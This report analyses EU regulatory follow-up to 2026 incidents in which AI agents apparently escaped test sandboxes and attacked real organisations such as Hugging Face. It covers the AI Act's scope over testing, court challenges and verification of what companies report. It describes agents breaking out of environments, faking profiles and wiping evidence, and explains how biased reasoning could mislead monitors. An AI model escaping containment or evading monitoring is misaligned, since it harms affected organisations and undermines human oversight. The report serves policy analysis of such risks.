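Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic most likely received new requests in October. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, dates the requests about the break-ins to that month. Euronews describes the AI Office as relying on voluntary documents, which it probably would not have done if it had already sent formal questions about the same incidents. According to Nemko Digital, the August round also left out some developers already in close dialogue with the Commission.

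Her October statements probably covered both rounds. If so, the Chinese companies she mentioned received their letters in August, while OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs in October. However, the two American companies may have received letters in both months.

The exact date in October is harder to establish. Punto Informatico writes that the AI Office sent the requests on the Scientific Panel's advice, and panel members did supply questions after their meeting. But dpa had reported by that afternoon that the Commission had demanded information. The Office may have written to the companies in early October and sent further questions after the meeting. Or perhaps Virkkunen was referring to the August round in the interview, and the first letters about the break-ins went out a few days later.

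She told the panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which was not among the four subjects she gave Euractiv in August. The August letters may already have contained this question, in which case the AI Office had asked every recipient with an advanced model about the weakness that made the summer's break-ins possible. If the question was new in October, perhaps only OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer it.

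### What the Commission wanted to know

The Commission has not published these letters either. The fullest description comes from Maximilian Henning's article *EU presses OpenAI, Anthropic for more details on AI safety incidents* on the news site Rapporteur, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised on 24 November. A Commission spokesperson said that the questions concerned:

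- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Henning describes a request for "additional information", which could mean another round of letters in November. More likely he meant the October requests, or questions that followed directly from them. Bloomberg's December report mentions only requests from October, which it says sought more detail about the breaches and any EU-based organisations they had hit.

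The number of incidents depends on how a company counts them. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also used accounts on four other services, so OpenAI could count this as one incident or at least five. The wiki and RubyGems would add to either total.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searched. Anthropic's search in July missed the January break-in. A useful answer would therefore include which tests the company searched, how far back it went and what would have counted as a hit. Without these details, the AI Office could not tell whether a low number reflected few incidents or a poor search.

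Effects in the EU are also difficult to trace. The wiki is in Austria, and Euronews reports that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. But to answer fully, Anthropic would need to know who owned the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious software and where they were. It may have to get that information from others. The systems' location also matters legally, because the Commission's authority over models still in testing was in dispute by October.

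The AI Office would want to know about changes in practice, such as whether OpenAI now runs its monitoring software on all its cybersecurity tests. Ideally, Anthropic would say who now checks, before a test begins, that the test environment has no internet connection, and what happens if the check fails.

The Office can compare these answers with the final incident reports that the Code requires. If a company's reply described improvements unrelated to the root cause given in its report, the Office would have good reason to ask again.

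### Why newer models may be harder to monitor

To monitor an agent, companies typically use software to read what the agent writes, including its reasoning and the commands it runs. This works well only if the written reasoning reliably indicates what the agent will do and the monitor can process all the text. Events in 2026 cast doubt on both conditions. A monitor that relied on Mythos 5's biased reasoning could have classified its attack on a real company as a harmless exercise. In the Hugging Face case, there was so much text that METR's researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable.

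These cases show that monitoring is difficult, but they don't prove that it gets harder with each new model. The Commission has not said which reports prompted its question. The panel's experts warned in October that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended. If they are right, companies will need better monitoring just to keep the risk at its current level.

The AI Office has its own reason to worry about this, since it relies on companies' incident reports. If monitoring gets worse, companies could report fewer incidents even as more occur.

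### The companies' replies

Both companies had replied by 4 December, when a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company has published its reply, and neither immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. Euronews's October report also contained no comment from them, according to Bot Mutiny.

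OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to be careful about what they say in public, because American regulators and people suing them could also read anything they published for the AI Office's benefit. The US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's Dublin speech, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A legal nonprofit had also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the breach of Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit".

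OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the Commission carry more weight than the documents they had volunteered, because either company could face a fine just for leaving out an incident.

### Where things stood in early December

In October the Commission had not opened the kind of formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic that can end in a fine. Several news reports that month said that it was "investigating" the two companies, which was true only in the everyday sense of the word. On 4 December its spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information".

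| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Sent to both companies, which had replied |
| Model evaluation under Article 92 | None announced |
| Order to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | Not opened, but reportedly in preparation |
| Fine | None |

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Its unnamed sources said the proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission opens proceedings only when it is considering a fine. It could still decide against opening them after reading the companies' replies.

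A model evaluation did not look imminent. The Commission must consult the AI Board before starting one, and Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no discussion of testing a particular model. The Board's next regular meeting is due in early March 2027, though the Commission might be able to consult it in writing before then.

Even if the Commission opened proceedings in December, a fine would probably be a long way off. In the much simpler Eurofield case, more than two years passed between the raids and the fine.

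## October 2026: does the law cover models that misbehave during testing?

The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned break-ins that happened while the companies were testing their models, and most of those models were not yet on the market. On 14 October Euronews reported that legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covers such cases. If it doesn't, the Commission may have had no right to demand some of the answers.

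Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He thinks legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development.

An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act can be enforced once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

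Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain than either of them. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, he sees no agreement yet on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. He thinks the difficulty is that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market.

### The argument that the Act does not apply

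Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

The July amendments left this exclusion unchanged, and it remains in the version in force, which Osborne Clarke reproduces. Legislators could not have considered the summer's break-ins, because the European Parliament and Council adopted the amendments on 8 July, three days before the weekend on which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

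The definition of a general-purpose AI model may be an even bigger obstacle for the Commission. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The duties in Chapter V and the power to request information apply only to general-purpose AI models, so neither covers an unreleased model if the definition excludes it.

OpenAI could also cite Article 2(6), which excludes models developed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", since it never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. That argument looks weak, because a company that uses what it learns from a model to build its next product would struggle to show that science was the sole purpose.

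### The argument that it does

Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Legislators listed development separately from release, which suggests they wanted the law to cover at least some of what happens before release.

The duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk supports this reading, because at least this duty applies to models that are not yet on the market. The two-week notification period starts at the latest when a model crosses the computation threshold, which happens during training, often months before release.

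The word "development" in Article 55 may describe where a risk comes from rather than when the duty begins. For example, an attacker could slip harmful text into the training data, and the model might misbehave only after its release. The provider would then have to address a risk from development even if the Act didn't cover unreleased models. The notification duty is stronger evidence that the Act covers them, but it only requires a company to tell the Commission about a model, so it doesn't prove that the safety duties start equally early.

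Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But the Commission describes the guidelines as its own interpretation, and the EU courts may interpret the Act differently.

The Code of Practice also addresses risks from a model's development and from a company's internal use of it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping its commitments, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. That would be a sensible way to start a conversation with a signatory, but signing a voluntary code doesn't enlarge the Commission's legal powers, and Meta never signed this one.

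The Commission's two public statements are not entirely consistent. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the Commission could enforce them during testing whether or not a model escapes. Perhaps it believes the duties apply throughout but chooses not to enforce them until somebody outside the company is affected. Officials may also not yet have settled on one position.

### Was an escape a test in real-world conditions?

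Article 2(8) ends with an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." At first sight, this exception applies to the break-ins, because the agents attacked real companies.

The definition of "testing in real-world conditions" fits the OpenAI and Anthropic tests much less well. Under Article 3(57), it means temporarily testing an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The two companies meant to test hacking ability in a simulated environment, not to try out a product under the conditions in which customers would use it. The definition also covers only AI systems, although an agent may count as one because it combines a model with software tools.

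The Commission could answer that what happened should matter more than what the company planned. Anthropic's test had an open internet connection, whatever the company believed. If only intentions counted, a company that deliberately tested a high-risk system on the public would need an approved plan under Article 60, while a company that accidentally tested a hacking agent on the public would escape the Act. This is a strong argument for changing the law, but a court would have to ignore most of the definition to accept it under the present law.

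### Three test cases

The Act almost certainly applies if a model already on sale in the EU breaks into another company during its provider's internal hacking test. Article 2(8) excludes only activity before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models, so the Commission almost certainly has the power to ask how that testing went. Using a special version without the usual safeguards would probably not exempt the provider, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model.

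GPT-5.6 Sol fits this case, because OpenAI had released it before the attack on Hugging Face.

If an unreleased model does the same thing in the same test, and the victim is outside the EU, the company has the stronger case under the law's text. The Commission's best chance would be if the model shared a pre-training run with one already on sale, because under its reading the two would count as a single model already on the market.

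The models' later release also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 were unreleased when they broke into real organisations, but Anthropic had released both by the time it found the break-ins on 24 July. Even if the Act did not cover the tests, reporting an incident is not a testing activity, and Anthropic now knew something important about models it was already selling. If the models were on the EU market, the Commission could therefore reasonably expect a report and a new risk assessment without having to show that the Act covers testing.

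If the unreleased model damages a company in Lyon, the Commission's position matters most but has the least support in the text. Article 2(1) applies to models based on where the provider markets them, not where they cause harm. The Act does cover some AI systems from outside the EU if people use their output in the EU, but the victim of an attack doesn't use the attacker's output in any normal sense.

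The Commission could borrow from competition law, where the EU courts let it act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. But the competition rules have no equivalent of Article 2(8).

A better argument starts from the Commission's view that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An attack that exposed Europeans' personal data would affect their rights. The Commission probably had something more ordinary in mind, such as a company using its own unreleased model to screen job applicants. Still, its view is closer to the official's position than anything in the real-world testing provisions.

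The summer's incidents match the three cases only roughly:

| Incident | Was the model on the market? | Known connection with the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Customers in the EU affected |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's research model | No | Customers in the EU affected |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Not yet | None made public |
| Anthropic: internal research model | No | None made public |
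| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | None made public |

The research model's attack on Hugging Face is the closest match for harm to an EU organisation, but Tech Policy Press describes Hugging Face as American, so its connection with the EU depends on its global operations and customers. The wiki in Graz that OpenAI's agents used as a message board is in the EU, but the agents may have done it little harm.

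Soares reports that Google disclosed another incident on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test. Whether the Act applied would depend on whether Google had already released the model.

In the other incident, Britain's AI Security Institute ran the test. Its agents, running on Anthropic's Mythos, created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence, according to Fortune (2026). The institute also found that OpenAI's Sol had taken "unsanctioned" actions. Sol was already on the market, so Article 2(8) would not exclude tests of it, but the Commission can't send the institute a request under Article 91 because the institute is not a provider. The Commission could only ask OpenAI what it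 had learned from the test and what it had changed.

### What the Commission may ask about an unreleased model

A request under Article 91 may cover any information necessary to assess the *provider's* compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because they already sell models. So the Commission can probably ask about an unreleased model if the answer helps it judge how the company handles a released one.

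For OpenAI, that would cover a good deal. Sol and the research model attacked Hugging Face together, so OpenAI would struggle to explain what Sol did without describing the other model. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. If they could have reached the weights of a released model from there, the incident would raise questions about that model's cybersecurity, whichever model had broken in.

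The Commission should also be able to ask for the facts it needs to decide whether the Act applies, such as which pre-training run produced the model and whether the company already uses it to provide a service in the EU. Otherwise, a company could end any inquiry by saying that the model was unreleased.

If Scannell is right, a request could not go much further than that. The Commission could not demand a full risk assessment of a model the company does not plan to release, or fine the company under Article 55 for testing it carelessly. Pandit suggested regulators could restrict internet access until a company fixes its safety problems. Doing so for an unreleased model would regulate activity that Article 2(8) excludes.

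The companies have sometimes acted as if the Act applied to testing. OpenAI filed an incident report about the Austrian wiki, though it may only have been cautious. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed none about its agents' attack on RubyGems in May. Soares says the Act required that report. If the Commission agrees, it already believes that the reporting duty covers escapes from tests.

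### How a company could go to court

A company that thinks a request goes too far can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul it. It has two months to do so, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. For a letter sent in early or mid-October, that period would end in mid- or late December.

The court hears such cases only against acts with binding legal effects. In competition law, a company can therefore challenge a formal decision that demands information, but not a simple request. The Commission called the August letters simple requests, so it might argue that nobody can challenge them. Winning that argument would be awkward for the Commission, because it can't easily fine a company for ignoring a non-binding letter.

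The company could argue that the Act doesn't cover the model, that the Commission doesn't need the information, or that the letter doesn't explain its purpose clearly enough. The last argument succeeded in 2016, when the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision requiring the cement maker HeidelbergCement to answer a long list of questions. The court found that the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. But the Commission had issued that decision in 2011, and it had dropped its investigation by the time the company won.

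Going to court doesn't suspend the deadline for answering. The company would have to ask the court separately for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious, irreparable harm. Most companies would probably find it safer to answer, state in writing that they dispute the Commission's authority, and sue at the same time. If they won, they could try to stop the Commission from using the answers.

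The other option is to refuse to answer, wait for a fine and challenge it. This is much riskier, because EU courts rarely excuse a company for misunderstanding the law, even when its lawyers gave it the wrong advice.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to reply, and neither had publicly announced a court challenge by early December. They could still raise the argument about testing if the Commission fined them for breaching Article 55, since a fine would be a separate decision.

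### Whether to change the law

The Commission has resisted calls for new rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, and that Virkkunen repeatedly said at the Dublin summit that the Act was enough. The EU argues that the Act makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026).

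Several members of the European Parliament disagree. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss had all spoken about gaps in the law that leave people and businesses in Europe only partly protected from AI companies' experiments. Scientific advisers have also called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

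Much of this debate is about liability, or who pays for the damage. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Benifei wants a new European approach. A liability law could help the company in Lyon without settling what Article 2(8) means. The AI Act already makes companies in official regulatory sandboxes, which are trial programmes supervised by a public authority, liable for damage their experiments cause to others.

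The EU's new Product Liability Directive probably won't fill the gap. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it comes too late for the summer's break-ins. Gori also points out that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against the company's will. He asks whether that defence should be enough, or whether somebody should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

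No formal proposal to amend Article 2(8) appears to have followed. The amendment could be short, for instance a sentence ending the exclusion as soon as a model acts on computers whose owners have not agreed to the test. Passing it would take longer. The July amendments took about eight months from proposal to adoption, even with an August deadline.

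## November and December 2026: pressure to go beyond questions

In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made the case for stricter enforcement in an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk summarised the letter on 24 November.

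The letter argues that the risks changed this year because the newest models, led by Mythos, became dangerously good at cyberattacks, and AI systems that had escaped control attacked European computer systems. It asks for three things:

- The Commission should follow up its information requests with every power it has, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market.
- The EU should build its own capacity to verify what companies say, because the most demanding duties rest on their own declarations.
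- The EU should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

The Commission decides AI Act cases, and the EU treaties require it to act independently of governments. But national leaders have a large say in the EU budget, which would have to pay for any new testing capacity, and they can back the Commission if the US government objects to a fine.

An earlier open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen also asked for full use of the powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre whose director signed it. Yoshua Bengio, now a member of the Scientific Panel, signed too.

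The demand that the Commission use "every power" makes more sense as a request to decide, for each poor answer, what happens next and by when. It need not mean using every power in every case. If a developer never published a training-data summary, an order to publish one would be enough, and taking its model off the market would be disproportionate.

### A claim the AI Office can read but not check

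The letter's second demand is probably the more important, because every later step depends on knowing whether the answers are true. It says the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Computing power is a good example because the arithmetic is short.

Suppose a company tells the AI Office that training its new model took 8.4 × 10^24 operations, a little under the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. It supports this with the usual estimate, six times 100 billion parameters times 14 trillion tokens. The arithmetic is correct, but if the company trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the company must notify the Commission and meet every duty in Article 55. If the Office had the model's weights, it could count the parameters but not the tokens, because the weights don't show how much text the company used.

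The Office might instead estimate the computation from the hardware. Suppose the company rented 10,000 chips for 35 days, each capable of at most 10^15 operations per second. Training never runs at full speed. The chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% of the maximum, or about 8.4 × 10^24 at 28%. Both percentages are plausible, so the rental invoice is consistent with both the true figure and the false one.

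The training logs could settle the question, since they normally record how much text the model has processed at each step. The Office can demand them in writing, but a company willing to give a false total could also leave out part of a log. Somebody would therefore have to judge whether the logs are complete, ideally on the company's own computers and with its engineers present.

Companies can be fined for misleading answers, so most probably wouldn't lie about how much computing power they used in training, a number many employees know. The Commission can also designate a capable model as carrying systemic risk regardless of how much computing power its training used. Underreporting is therefore mainly a problem with mid-sized developers near the threshold. For the leading companies, evaluation results matter more, and even an honest answer about those can mislead, since a model may have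 failed a test for dangerous capabilities only because the testers gave up early.

Christoph warned in May that the EU could use up its credibility on paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no useful safety information. Without a way to check what providers submit, the Office would have trouble telling such paperwork from a good answer.

### Reasons to keep talking

The Commission has preferred dialogue from the start, and the companies speak well of it. When enforcement began, OpenAI's Tom Gordon said it had "collaborated closely" with the Commission, and Google said it was "dedicated to meeting all applicable rules", according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Such statements are easy to make, but there is a serious argument for the Commission's preference.

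The Office learns about most incidents from the companies themselves. If every report led to a threat of fines, companies would have less reason to search their old test runs thoroughly. Anthropic searched its own in July without anyone ordering it to, and punishing it for what it found might discourage similar searches.

The Commission could avoid much of this by fining companies for hiding incidents or failing to look for them, and being more lenient with those that report promptly. But it would have to announce this policy in advance and keep to it when people press for a large fine.

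The same national leaders had received industry's complaint about burden a month before the open letter. In The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), published on 15 October, 59 leaders from science, technology and business wrote that Europe competes with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power. The first of their five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation". Their letter is about European competitiveness in general, not the August requests.

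The two letters conflict less than they seem to, because Article 55 affects few European companies. The Commission could simplify the training-data form for European start-ups and still test the largest models thoroughly. The conflict would become real as European companies grew and computing power got cheaper, because more of them would cross the 10^25 threshold unless the Commission raised it.

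Secrecy is harder to reconcile with verification. The logs that would settle the question about tokens also show how a company mixes its data and runs its training, which its competitors would want to know. CCIA Europe had already opposed the rules on deep access to models. Inspectors could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, but that would make their work harder for others to check.

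### The threat of American tariffs

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google about $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that President Trump called the fines "Illegal" and "highly discriminatory". Trump spoke of opening a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to US tariffs in response to foreign trade practices the United States considers unfair, and threatened tariffs if the EU did not reverse the fines. The Next Web wrote in August that enforcing the AI Act would add to this dispute.

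Retaliation can also target individuals. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X, the US State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law behind the fine.

Trump's tariff threat concerned a different law, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under Chapter V of the AI Act. European questions may be harder to call discriminatory when the US Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. But both companies are American, and a first fine on either would invite the comparison with Google.

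If trade pressure sways the Commission, outsiders may never know. The Act does not list tariffs among the factors for setting a fine, but the Commission has much more discretion over whether to open proceedings. A case quietly dropped to avoid tariffs would look the same to outsiders as one dropped for lack of evidence.

Some in Brussels hope that the American midterm elections will make this easier. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many of them had campaigned for AI safety rules. Echikson and Bologa consider AI safety and data centres the most likely areas of agreement between the two sides. They quote Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre, who warns that Trump keeps a legislative veto and extensive foreign-policy powers, and that domestic constraints could even encourage him to be more active abroad. Trump can impose tariffs under Section 301 without a vote in Congress,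 so the election did little to remove the immediate threat.

### The push for global rules

According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after the elections. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again.

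These efforts had started before the elections. On 22 September the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) puts the number of countries at 20 and reports that the United States was rejecting any push for regulation at the time. France then proposed that the G7 coordinate safety evaluations and share information about incidents through a new working group. The Trump administration blocked that plan, according to Echikson and Bologa.

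Little changed in November. Trump again rejected global AI regulation, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global AI safety pact after a new warning from Anthropic about powerful AI, according to a Politico report summarised in BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*. Two days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said a global safety board needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

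The proposed board is named similarly to the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That body coordinates financial regulators and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them. A similar board for AI could still help with verification. For instance, if Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested a model, the AI Office could compare the results with the company's answer. The board would be much less effective without the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

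Christoph describes a more modest forum that already exists, an international network on AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The network is developing shared methods for testing and documentation, which would help the Office even if no pact follows.

### How long it took under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has faced this situation before under the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. Christoph calls the enforcement of that law the closest precedent for the AI Office. Days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Commission sent X the first formal request for information under the law, asking about illegal content and disinformation on the platform.

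| Date | Step in the X case | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | Request for information | – |
| 18 December 2023 | Formal proceedings | Just over 2 months |
| 12 July 2024 | Preliminary findings | Almost 7 months |
| 5 December 2025 | Fine of €120 million | Almost 17 months |

The whole process took almost 26 months. At that pace, a case that began with the October 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic would reach formal proceedings in December 2026, which matches Bloomberg's report. A fine would follow in about December 2028. The models in question would be long out of date by then, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

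The fine also had little to do with the first request. The Commission fined X because the platform's paid blue checkmarks misled users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The investigation into illegal content was still open. The first letters under the AI Act may likewise lead to cases about something other than their original questions.

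Settling was not much quicker. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok on TikTok's advertising archive, more than 21 months after opening proceedings against the company. TikTok avoided a fine over the archive.

There seems to be no official count of how many early requests led to proceedings, but one large batch allows a rough comparison. In January 2024 the Commission asked 17 platforms and search engines how they gave researchers access to data. By the end of that April it had opened proceedings over data access at four of them: TikTok, AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram. Those proceedings also covered other subjects, so the January letters may not have caused them. At the same rate, about seven or eight of the 30-odd recipients of the August letters would face proceedings, but a single batch is a weak basis for a forecast.

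### Why the comparison may mislead

Much of the evidence against X was visible from outside the company, since anybody could buy a blue checkmark or try to search the advertising archive. The AI Office can also see from outside whether a provider has published a training-data summary, so copyright cases might move at least as fast as the X case did. But a dispute about how a company monitored its tests in May 2026 depends on records that only the company has, and the Office can't inspect a model provider's premises to look for them.

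X was also an unusual opponent. It had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation before the law's duties began, and Musk attacked the Commission in public. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice and answered the Commission's letters. They may be more willing to offer commitments, which could shorten a case, or the Commission may spend longer talking to them before opening a case.

The politics of a fine have also changed since 2023. The Commission opened the X case while Biden was the American president and finished it under Trump. Nobody outside the Commission knows how much of the 17-month wait for a decision was spent on legal work.

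X could not dispute that the Digital Services Act covered its platform, which the Commission had formally designated in April 2023. In a first case against OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission would also have to settle whether the AI Act covers models still in testing.
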